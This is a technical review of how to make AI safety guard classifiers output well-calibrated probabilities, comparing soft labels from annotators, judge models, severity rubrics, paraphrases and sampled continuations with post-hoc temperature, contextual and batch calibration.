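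The clearest evidence that annotators disagree because their values differ comes from the 2023 competition. Three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim annotators saw hate and the others did not. Random mistakes would have gone both ways. Such a tweet gets a soft label of 0.5, which looks like general uncertainty although each group was unanimous. If only one of the six annotators had been a Muslim immigrant, the same tweet would have had a label of about 0.17. Soft labels therefore depend on who is on the panel, and an operator whose users differ from the annotators can't assume that those users would vote in the same proportions.

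A developer can keep this information by predicting each annotator's vote separately and combining the predictions later, with whatever weights suit the users. The three best systems in the 2025 competition did this, but on irony, sarcasm and other tasks unrelated to safety. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in training, so the results don't show whether the approach works for new annotators. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. Average confidence on wrong predictions at the boundary between hateful and offensive fell to 0.50, but accuracy on disputed offensive posts fell from 45% to 25%.

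## Can models supply the soft labels instead of people?

Models can grade millions of messages, far more than any developer could afford to have twenty people label. Developers have made graded targets for guards by counting the votes of several judge models, asking one strong model for a severity score, pooling a guard's own scores across paraphrases, and sampling continuations of an unfinished reply to see how it turns out. Most of these methods produce numbers that look like probabilities but are not, and a guard trained on them inherits the errors of the models that produced them. The results come from guards and similar safety detectors, unlike most of the evidence on label smoothing and annotators' votes, but none of the studies compares the calibration of otherwise identical guards trained on hard and soft labels.

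### Votes from several judge models

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for jailbreaks that build up over several turns. MD-Judge, a HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's GPT-4o each judge every chatbot reply. The target is the share of these three models that classify the reply as harmful, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A small network learns to predict this share from the chatbot's internal state, using the usual log loss.

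A soft label from three judge models looks just like one from three human annotators. But when each message goes to different people, their individual mistakes partly cancel out over many similar messages. The same three models judge every reply, so a mistake they share repeats across similar replies. Here, each judge reads only the reply, not the conversation before it. A reply such as "Yes, that amount would be enough" might complete a poisoning plan, yet all three judges would probably call it harmless.

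Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of unsafe messages. If their mistakes are independent, all three label the same unsafe message safe only 0.8% of the time. If half of each judge's misses come from a shared blind spot, that rises to about 10%.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots shared by their three judges could bias the labels. Their evaluation can't detect this bias, because the same judges decide when a test conversation counts as jailbroken. They also regenerated any harmless conversation in which a judge had flagged a reply, so every target of 1/3 or 2/3 comes from an attack, whereas in ordinary traffic a single flag may well be a false alarm. They don't report calibration error and didn't try a version with hard labels.

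Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, measured how often unanimous judges are wrong. They built a dataset of 1.5 million images, requests about images and replies to those requests. Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL, a guard for images and text, judged the requests and replies. Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", so there are 12 possible combinations of verdicts. The developers grouped these into five levels, based on how often items with each combination were unsafe according to the published labels of two other datasets.

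| Verdicts of the three judges | Requests labelled unsafe | Replies labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Disputed, leaning safe | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Disputed, leaning unsafe | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| All unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

About one in 15 of the replies that all three judges called safe had a published label of "unsafe". Some of those labels may be wrong. Still, a soft label based on the share of judges who voted "unsafe" would be 0 for all these replies, which is no better than a hard label.

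The measured rates would make better targets than the vote shares. A unanimously "safe" reply would get 0.066 instead of 0, and the target would be an estimate of how often such replies are really unsafe, at least in similar data. Wang and colleagues used the rates only to define the levels. For training, they number the levels from 1 to 5 and spread each label over the neighbouring levels by a fixed rule:

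$$t_\ell \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-y)^2}{2 \times 0.75^2}\right)$$

Here *y* is the judges' level and *t<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the target probability of level *ℓ*. When the judges unanimously rate a message "safe", the lowest level gets 69%, the next 29% and the middle one 2%. Like label smoothing, this rule adds the same doubt to every message with the same label, but it puts most of it on adjacent levels.

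The guard then converts its predicted levels into a risk score from 0 to 100. If it matched the targets exactly, it would score the five levels at about 8, 26, 50, 74 and 92. These scores happen to be within 11 points of the measured unsafe rates, so the guard might be fairly well calibrated on similar data. However, the paper doesn't report its calibration error.

The thresholds used to evaluate this guard suggest that the same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. The developers chose thresholds to maximise F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are really unsafe. If scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, or about 40 for this guard's average F1 of 81%. The developers used 20 or 25 on nine of the eleven outside benchmarks and 65 on another. This is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because F1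 sometimes hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds.

Wang and colleagues compared hard and soft versions of the five-level targets, but only by F1. Across three model sizes, average F1 ranged from 79.8% to 80.9% with hard targets and from 80.4% to 81.2% with soft ones. A guard trained only on the unanimous cases, with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", reached 68%. Its low score may be due to easier training examples, since the disputed cases were left out, rather than the lack of graded labels.

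A guard can still be better than the labels it learned from. Five people assigned levels to 600 cases. The judges' original levels matched the most common human choice 52.5% of the time, and the trained guard's levels matched it 59.8%. Training probably averaged out some of the judges' random mistakes, but it can't remove the mistakes they share.

### Severity scores from one strong model

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had a single model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro, score messages from 0 to 100 using a detailed rubric, then trained an 8-billion-parameter guard to reproduce the scores. Each score is a sum of points. In one example, the guard gives a reply about torture 80 points for detailed violent methods, 8 for concentrating on them, 3 for describing several and 3 because violence takes up at least half of the text. The total of 94 measures how bad the reply is, not the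 probability that it is unsafe.

FlexGuard's default severity thresholds are 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. If a message's true severity is 50, its probability of being unsafe is 1 under the strict and moderate policies and 0 under the loose one. Its severity score stays at 50 whichever policy the operator applies, so the score can't be a calibrated probability for all three policies.

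A severity score can also hide uncertainty. A coded message might be equally likely to be a harmless riddle with a severity of 10 or a request for a bomb with a severity of 90. Its expected severity is 50, the same as a message that is certainly moderate. Under the loose policy, the coded message has a 50% chance of being unsafe, while the moderate one has none. As with vote shares, an operator would need a sample labelled under its own policy to turn the scores into probabilities.

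Ding and colleagues describe FlexGuard's score as calibrated, but they use the word to mean making the judge's scores agree with existing binary labels. They rescale a message's score to between 0 and 40 if its label in the source dataset is safe, and to between 40 and 100 if it is unsafe. A raw score of 50 therefore becomes either 20 or 70. This raised the judge's agreement with people's severity ratings from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on replies. But it also moves borderline messages away from the boundary, in a direction that depends on a single hard label.

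The last stage of training also distorts the guard's scores, because it rewards a small absolute error. The distance measures in the irony competition have the same flaw. Suppose the guard can't tell a group of messages apart, and 60% of them have a target of 20 while 40% have a target of 80. The guard earns the highest reward by answering 20 for all of them instead of the average, 44.

The most useful experiment in *FlexGuard* tests whether soft labels help because they are soft or because they carry information about each message. A guard trained on hard labels had an average F1 of 64.3% on prompts and 64.6% on replies across the three policies. Ding and colleagues then replaced each label with a random score, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 20 for safe messages and 80 for unsafe ones. F1 was 64.6% on prompts and fell to 58.5% on replies. With the judge's rescaled scores, it was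 77.9% and 77.7%. Soft labels therefore improved F1 only when the scores depended on the individual message. However, F1 measures the verdicts rather than calibration, and the label smoothing results show that uninformative softness can improve calibration without improving the verdicts.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. FlexGuard learns from scores that its teacher writes out. A developer could also use a teacher's probability of "unsafe" directly as the soft label. If the teacher gives 0.97 to a certain kind of message, the student learns 0.97, even if only 80% of such messages are unsafe. Distillation can smooth out random variation in the teacher's scores, such as the effect of a misspelling, but it copies any consistent overconfidence. WildGuard, whose confidence on prompts was off by 14 points on average, would be a poor teacher unless the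 developer corrected its probabilities first, perhaps by temperature scaling.

### A guard's own scores, pooled over paraphrases

A guard can also supply its own targets. To make scores depend less on wording, *Guarding the Meaning* uses a small language model to write several paraphrases of each reply, scores them all with the guard, and pools the scores into one target. It then trains the guard to match this target on every paraphrase, without any safety labels.

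The pooling rule takes account of skew, meaning whether the scores have a longer tail on one side. It converts each probability of "safe" into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and computes a measure of skew from the quartiles:

$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

*Q*<sub>1</sub>, *Q*<sub>2</sub> and *Q*<sub>3</sub> are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Suppose five paraphrases have "safe" scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. Then *B* is 0.74, which means a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so the rule takes the 25th percentile, 0.25, as the target. The average would have been 0.48 and the median 0.30. If the long tail is on the unsafe side, the rule takes the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it takes the 40th.

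This is cautious when a few wordings make a harmful reply look safe, but not when only a few reveal the harm. For example, scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 give a target of 0.75. If the first paraphrase was the only one that made the harm obvious, training teaches the guard to ignore it.

The table shows the ECE on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels.

| Guard | Before training | Average as target | Median as target | Skew-aware target |
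|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.249 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.489 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.242 |

The paper reports improvements of up to 40%, but the largest in these results is 35%, for the smaller Llama Guard. The average improvement is 11%. Both Granite Guardian models started with the lowest errors and got worse under every pooling rule. The smaller one's error nearly doubled with skew-aware targets.

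These results do not support the paper's suggestion that consistency alone makes a guard well calibrated. A guard that gives every paraphrase of a harmful reply a 0.95 probability of being safe is consistent but badly wrong. More likely, training improved calibration by making overconfident guards less extreme. This would explain why it helped Llama Guard and ShieldGemma but not the Granite models, which had little overconfidence to correct. For the smaller Llama Guard, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points while ECE fell by 10, so more accurate verdicts explain only part of the improvement in calibration.

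Training can make a guard more consistent without making it right. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a 0.21 probability of being safe and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a probability of 0.90. After training, the scores were closer together, at 0.12 and 0.44, but the guard now classifies both sentences as unsafe, although the second reads like ordinary security advice.

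The targets also depend on the quality of the paraphrases. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the original meaning. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by the developers' own criterion. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but it then found less than 7% of the pairs that met the criterion. If a supposed paraphrase turns a refusal into an offer to help, pooling the two scores trains the guard to ignore the difference.

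### Sampled outcomes

The opening of a reply may not reveal whether the rest will be harmful. "Here is a general overview" could introduce safety advice or instructions for making a weapon. *ProbGuard* estimates the risk by letting the chatbot finish the reply many times. For each opening of 5 to 15 tokens, it samples 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens, and a judge model labels each complete reply *R<sub>n</sub>* as unsafe (*J* = 1) or safe (*J* = 0). The target is the share judged unsafe:

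$$t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J(R_n)$$

If 4 of the 16 replies are unsafe, the target is 0.25. This number estimates how often replies are unsafe, which a severity score or a share of judges' votes does not. The guard learns to predict it using log loss. It takes as input the user's prompt and, for each step of the opening, the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens with their probabilities.

The developers tested the guard on the first ten tokens of replies from three chatbots, using prompts from three safety datasets, and compared it with 13 other methods. For each measure, the table gives the best result among those 13, so the two figures in the same row may come from different methods. All scores compare predictions with the sampled targets.

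| Chatbot and prompts | ProbGuard Brier | Best other Brier | ProbGuard ECE | Best other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 8B, WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3 8B, S-Eval | 0.056 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3 8B, S-Eval | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
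| Gemma 2 9B, PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 9B, S-Eval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in every row and the lowest ECE in all but one. Its average Brier score is 0.029, against 0.142 for the best single competitor, the version of Qwen3Guard that monitors replies as the chatbot writes them. Its average ECE is 0.037, against 0.131.

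Sixteen samples still leave some noise in the targets. *ProbGuard* compares estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 128 continuations per opening, for Qwen3 on the PKU prompts. The typical difference was 0.10 with 8 samples, 0.07 with 16, 0.05 with 32 and 0.03 with 64. With 16 samples, 3.6% of openings fell on the other side of the decision threshold from the 128-sample estimate, and doubling to 32 samples reduced this to 2.8%. These differences imply that sampling noise contributes roughly 0.005 to the guard's Brier score of 0.014 on the same data. No guard could predict this noise, so ProbGuard's estimates of the true risk are probably somewhat better than its score suggests.

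The large gap between this guard and the others overstates its advantage, partly because none of the others trained on this target. Most of them judge the text already written. If a chatbot has written ten harmless tokens, an ordinary guard may correctly call them safe and still score badly here, because the chatbot often goes on to write something harmful.

In another experiment, the developers gave the guard the opening's ordinary tokens instead of the chatbot's probabilities. Its Brier score on Qwen3 and the PKU prompts rose only from 0.014 to 0.016, while the best competitor scored 0.115. Most of the guard's advantage evidently comes from training for this task rather than from the unusual input, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of soft labels from that of hard ones.

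The targets also depend on one judge model, which the developers trained themselves. On 1,000 labelled replies from the PKU dataset, it caught 94.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If it makes mistakes at random and at the same rates on the sampled replies, an opening with a true risk *s* gets an average target of

$$0.944\,s + 0.058\,(1-s) = 0.058 + 0.886\,s$$

This is almost exactly the formula for label smoothing with ε = 0.11. An opening that never leads to an unsafe reply gets an average target of about 0.06, and one that always does gets 0.94. In the same test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 41% of the safe replies, so if GPT-5 were the judge, the first kind of opening would get an average target of about 0.41. The evaluation can't reveal these errors, because the same judge produced the test targets.

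The main text of *ProbGuard* includes no version of the guard trained on hard labels, so it doesn't show that soft labels alone produced the guard's calibration. A fair test would use the verdict on one random continuation as a hard label and draw a new continuation on every pass through the data. The average loss would then be the same as with the soft label, as it is with annotators' votes. A developer could also draw one continuation from each of 16 different openings instead of 16 from the same opening, and the guard might learn more from the same number of samples. Using the majority verdict of the 16 as the label would distort the targets, as it does with annotators' votes.

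Sampling outcomes works only when the outcome is still undecided. A finished message has no continuations to sample, and any remaining doubt is about what the message means or how the policy applies to it.

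## Is temperature scaling after training enough?

Temperature scaling can usually bring a classifier's average confidence close to its accuracy if the operator has labelled examples of the traffic the classifier will meet. It adjusts one number without retraining the model. In the most careful comparison so far, on cyberbullying comments, it improved calibration far more than label smoothing did, and a slightly more flexible correction matched the annotators' votes better than retraining on those votes did. But a single temperature cannot correct a classifier that is confidently wrong about one kind of message, and temperatures fitted on one dataset have done little to improve safety classifiers' calibration on others.

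### Fitting a temperature

Let *z* be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". Temperature scaling divides it by a positive number *T* before turning it into a probability:

$$p_T(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Temperature scaling can completely reverse simple overconfidence like that of the hypothetical guard in the second section, which was right about 90% of new messages while training pushed its logits further apart. When the logits differed by 4, the guard's confidence was 0.982, and a temperature of 1.82 brings that back to 0.90. At a difference of 8, a temperature of 3.64 does the same.

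To fit the temperature, the operator collects labelled messages that the guard did not train on, records *z* for each, and chooses the *T* with the lowest log loss. The log loss has a single lowest point as a function of 1/*T*, so a simple search finds it.

For the ten invented messages in the first section, the best temperature is about 4.2. A score of 0.98 becomes 0.72, 0.94 becomes 0.66, and 0.05 becomes 0.33. The table compares the results with those of a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.6.

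| Measure | Original scores | *T* = 4.2 | Constant score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Log loss | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The rescaled scores are slightly better than the constant. Ten messages are far too few for a real fit, and an operator should measure the result on messages that weren't used to choose *T*.

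Average confidence is still 0.02 above accuracy, because minimising log loss does not force the two to be equal. At the best temperature, the gap between confidence and correctness averages zero only if we weight each prediction by the size of its *z*. Predictions with extreme logits therefore count most in the fit, which can lower the log loss while slightly raising the ECE.

### What a single temperature leaves unchanged

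Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of *z*, so every message stays on the same side of 0.5. It also keeps the messages in the same order, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. Decisions at other thresholds can change. The homework helper from the first section blocks everything above 0.1, so without scaling it would let through the two messages scored at 0.05. Scaling raises their scores to 0.33, so it blocks both, including one that is unsafe.

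A single temperature can make a guard's confidence match its accuracy overall but not within any group of messages. Suppose a guard gives every verdict a confidence of 0.98. Half the messages are in standard English, where 99% of its verdicts are right, and half are in an unfamiliar slang, where only 60% are right. Overall accuracy is 79.5%, so the best temperature, 2.87, sets every confidence to 0.795. The overall ECE is now zero, and an operator who checked only that figure would think the guard was perfectly calibrated, even though it is underconfident by 19.5 points in standard English and overconfident by the same amount in slang.

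The same problem arises when most of a guard's mistakes are of one kind. The error rates Liu and colleagues report for the original Llama Guard on the WildGuardMix prompts imply that about 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right, but only 67% of its "safe" ones. Temperature scaling treats the two verdicts symmetrically, so scores of 0.95 and 0.05 always get the same confidence.

Hu found a more extreme case among general-purpose models used as moderators. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed only 8% of harmful ones. Its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. A temperature of 9.0 reduced its overall ECE from 0.368 to 0.118, but the model still flagged 85% of harmless items.

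Platt scaling adds a shift to the rescaling, so the score becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* = 0. A positive *b* raises every unsafe score, which the original Llama Guard needs on WildGuardMix. This shift can also move messages across 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do, so Platt scaling can reduce misses but add false alarms at that threshold. It still can't separate English from slang if the guard gives both the same logits. Liu and colleagues did not test Platt scaling.

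Good calibration on average also doesn't guarantee the error rate at a particular threshold. According to *ConformalGuard* (2026), neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a single number, ensures that a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of harmless messages will stay within that limit. An operator with such a limit has to check the threshold on labelled harmless messages.

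### Temperatures that move between datasets

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error when the operator can fit the temperature on data similar to the data the classifier will see in use. Hu pooled seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, and tested it on the other half. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral 7B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.198 to 0.035. Hu did not rescale the four dedicated guards in the same benchmark.

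Liu and colleagues did apply temperature scaling to guard models, but under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had no validation set, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used that temperature on every dataset. More than half of XSTest's 450 prompts are harmless ones that resemble dangerous ones, so it is an unusual sample of traffic.

Temperature scaling lowered average ECE only from 0.211 to 0.205 across the six guards that label prompts. This small gain is misleading because it comes entirely from XSTest, one of the seven test sets in the average. Without XSTest, average ECE was 0.220 before scaling and 0.221 after. The original Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on XSTest, but only from 0.298 to 0.291 on the other six test sets.

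The results on replies were somewhat better. The table gives each guard's average ECE over four datasets of replies, none of which was used to choose the temperature. It also includes two methods that need no labels, contextual calibration and batch calibration. The first column of figures shows the probability each guard gave to "safe" when the prompt and the reply were each a single space.

| Guard | "Safe" for a blank reply | Original ECE | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
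|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.731 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.992 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 | 0.236 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.988 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.294 | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.531 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.221 |
| WildGuard | 0.777 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 0.988 | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.384 | 0.276 |
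| HarmBench (Mistral) | 0.917 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
| MD-Judge | 0.893 | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.146 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards, though the average improvement was only about 1.4 percentage points. It made MD-Judge's calibration worse on all four datasets, raising its average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. MD-Judge had the best calibration before scaling, and Liu and colleagues did not find it overconfident, so the temperature from XSTest probably lowered confidence that was already about right.

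In an appendix, Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guard models on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, then tested them on the test part. This in-domain scaling gave a lower average ECE than the temperature fitted on 450 XSTest examples. On prompts, the three models' average ECE was 0.253 without scaling, 0.241 with the XSTest temperature and 0.187 with the in-domain one. On replies, the XSTest temperature raised it from 0.127 to 0.135, while the in-domain one lowered it to 0.100.

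Even so, an ECE of 0.187 is poor. One reason may be the one-sided errors described above, which no temperature can fix. The fit may also have been imprecise with so few examples. Liu and colleagues also capped the temperature at 5, while five of Hu's six models needed a higher one.

### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration estimates a guard's bias from an input with no content, such as a single space. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gave that label for the blank input, and we can then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In terms of logits, this simply subtracts the blank input's value:

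$$z' = z - z_{\text{blank}}$$

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased classifier would give every label equal probability when the input is blank. This makes sense if the labels are, say, two news topics, but a blank message is harmless, so a good safety classifier should call it safe. The method therefore treats a correct answer as a bias and removes it.

WildGuard, for example, gave a blank prompt a 0.995 probability of being safe. The correction therefore adds 5.3 to *z* for every prompt, which turns an unsafe score of 0.03 into 0.86. On two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.002 and from 0.063 to 0.001, because the corrected guard rated nearly every prompt as almost certainly unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587.

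The results on replies fit this explanation. The five guards that gave a blank reply at least a 0.89 probability of being safe all got worse, by 7 to 22 percentage points. Aegis Defensive, which wrongly leaned towards "unsafe", improved the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input is a poor way to estimate bias when the guard has to read both a prompt and a long reply. That may contribute, but the false assumption about blank messages seems to explain most of the pattern.

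Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it lowered average ECE for every guard except WildGuard. The average across all six guards still rose slightly, from 0.211 to 0.215. Much of the benefit probably comes from the test data. Several guards missed many unsafe prompts, and two of the seven datasets had no safe prompts, so pushing scores towards "unsafe" was likely to help. In ordinary traffic, where most messages are safe, the same push would mainly add false alarms. Contextual calibration also did better than temperature scaling on prompts written as jailbreaks, where the six guards' average ECE was 0.51 uncorrected, 0.49 with temperature scaling and 0.44 with contextual calibration.

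Batch calibration estimates the bias from real traffic instead. It averages the guard's probabilities for each label over a batch of unlabelled messages, divides each message's probabilities by those averages, and rescales them to sum to 1. This implicitly assumes that the two labels should be about equally common in the batch. Suppose 1% of messages are unsafe and the guard's average unsafe score is correctly 0.01. The correction would then raise a score of 0.01 to 0.5.

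Batch calibration lowered MD-Judge's ECE by roughly 0.01 on each of the three reply datasets where about half the replies were unsafe. But on WildGuardMix, where only 17% were unsafe, it raised the ECE from 0.077 to 0.229. On SimpleSafetyTests, where everything is harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249 by lowering the guard's confidence in correct "unsafe" verdicts. An operator could avoid both failures by supplying the true prevalence of unsafe content, but estimating it requires labels.

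### Calibrating against retraining on votes

Unlike these experiments, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, by Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, directly compares temperature scaling with soft labels. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. The task was to predict how the annotators split between "mild", "moderate" and "severe". All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

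They fine-tuned two versions of the text classifier DeBERTa-v3-base to make two yes-or-no decisions: whether a comment is worse than mild, and whether it is severe. One version learned from the vote shares, and its "matched twin" learned from the majority label, with the same data and training settings. They split the comments into ten parts, keeping all comments on the same Instagram post together, and tested each version on each part after training it on the other nine.

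They also tried a more flexible correction than temperature scaling. It takes the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities, mixes them using nine fitted weights, adds three fitted shifts and converts the result back into probabilities. The table ranks the results by Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the prediction and the vote share, summed over the three levels.

| Training target | Correction after training | Brier score |
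|---|---|---|
| Majority label | None | 0.294 |
| Majority label, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | None | 0.271 |
| Majority label | Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| Majority label | 12-number map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| Majority label | Temperature fitted to votes | 0.161 |
| Votes | None | 0.155 |
| Majority label | 12-number map fitted to votes | 0.144 |
| Majority label, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | 12-number map fitted to votes | 0.143 |
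| Votes | 12-number map fitted to votes | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling improved the score about five times as much as label smoothing did, and it used no information about how the votes split. After correction with the vote-fitted map, the model trained on majority labels beat the uncorrected model trained on votes. Also retraining on votes gained only another 0.007. Smoothing's advantage over hard labels almost vanished once both models had the same correction, so combining smoothing with the correction had little benefit.

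The weak result for smoothing partly reflects the choice of ε. A setting of 0.1 leaves at least 90% of the target on the majority level, although for most of these comments no level received more than three of the five votes. Bisharat and colleagues also tested SORD, another fixed rule that doesn't use the split of votes. It gives a comment labelled "mild" a target of about 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe. Without any correction, SORD reached 0.167, better than the majority-trained model with a temperature. A developer who happened to choose the right amount of softening in advance could therefore match temperature scaling, but fitting the amount afterwards is easier.

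No model could reach zero error, because five votes are a sample of what people think. Bisharat and colleagues put the noise floor at 0.069. By that estimate, temperature scaling closed 50% of the gap between the original model and the floor, the vote-fitted map closed 67%, and training on votes closed 70%. The floor is probably too low, since it treats the split among the five votes as the population's true split, and small samples tend to look more unanimous than the population. The usual correction for five votes would raise the floor to about 0.086 and the three percentages to roughly 54%, 72% and 75%, in the same order.

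The small gain from training on votes seems to be real. Bisharat and colleagues found it with all five random starts they tried, and in all ten parts of the data when they scored the models against a vote held out from training and calibration. A developer who already has the votes can get this gain by retraining. Collecting five votes per comment just to fit the correction would be wasteful, because the correction did equally well when fitted with one, with a Brier score of 0.146 either way.

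### What a good fit to the votes can hide

A model can get a low Brier score in this experiment with little information about individual comments. Bisharat and colleagues built a simple lookup that takes only the model's predicted level and returns the average vote split for comments with that prediction. Its Brier score was 0.154, about the same as that of the uncorrected model trained on votes. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning how divided people are in general, and the corrected models could still hardly predict which comments people would dispute.

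The vote-fitted map also worked on two general language models that had never trained on these comments. It reduced the Brier score of Qwen3.6 27B from 0.342 to 0.149, close to the fine-tuned classifier's 0.144. GPT-4o-mini, whose average confidence had been 0.96, reached 0.160. These results are encouraging for guards built on language models, although the lookup shows that such a score can require very little information.

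The models did worst on unanimous comments, where their Brier scores were 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments with a three-to-two split. Models trained on labels that reflect disagreement rarely put nearly all the probability on one level. Some of this error is unavoidable. If 70% of all annotators would call a comment mild and 30% moderate, five people will sometimes all say "mild" by chance, and a prediction of exactly those percentages then scores 0.18. But a guard probably sees many more clear cases than this dataset contains, so underconfidence on them would matter more.

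Severe comments, which include threats and encouragement of suicide, may matter most to a guard developer, but training on votes had no clear benefit for them. Only 487 comments had a severe majority. Before correction, the vote-trained model classified them slightly better on average, with an F1 of 0.675 against 0.663, but it led in only four of the ten parts of the data. After correction, the majority-trained model had the lower Brier score in six of the ten. The annotators' majority labelled 5.1% of all comments severe, compared with 4.4% for the majority-trained model and 3.5% for the vote-trained model.

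Bisharat and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other datasets that include annotators' votes. The table shows how much of the gap to each dataset's noise floor the models closed.

| Dataset | Temperature | Vote-fitted map | Training on votes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying, three levels | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony, yes or no | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse of chatbots, five levels | 27% | 22% | 32% |

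Temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement every time, but on the abuse data even the best method left two thirds of the gap. The richer map helped only on the cyberbullying data. It added nothing on the irony data, perhaps because with two classes only three of its parameters affect the result. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" also has two classes. The map for five levels has 30 parameters and may have fitted the training data too closely.

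The comparison shows that an overconfident classifier of this kind can get most of the available improvement in matching people's votes without soft labels during training, at least when it is tested on the same sort of comments it trained on. It doesn't show that the same is true of a guard with billions of parameters, which may also have to judge instructions for a crime or a chatbot's reply. All the comments were cyberbullying, so the models never had to separate harmful content from harmless content. The experiment also didn't test the models on changed traffic or against people trying to evade them.

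### The labels behind a temperature

The same classifier had a Brier score of 0.182 with a temperature fitted to majority labels and 0.161 with one fitted to votes. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested nine combinations of data and model, using photographs and sentence pairs. In all nine, the model's confidence matched the human votes better when the temperature was fitted to votes than when it was fitted to majority labels, with differences in Brier score from 0.002 to 0.134.

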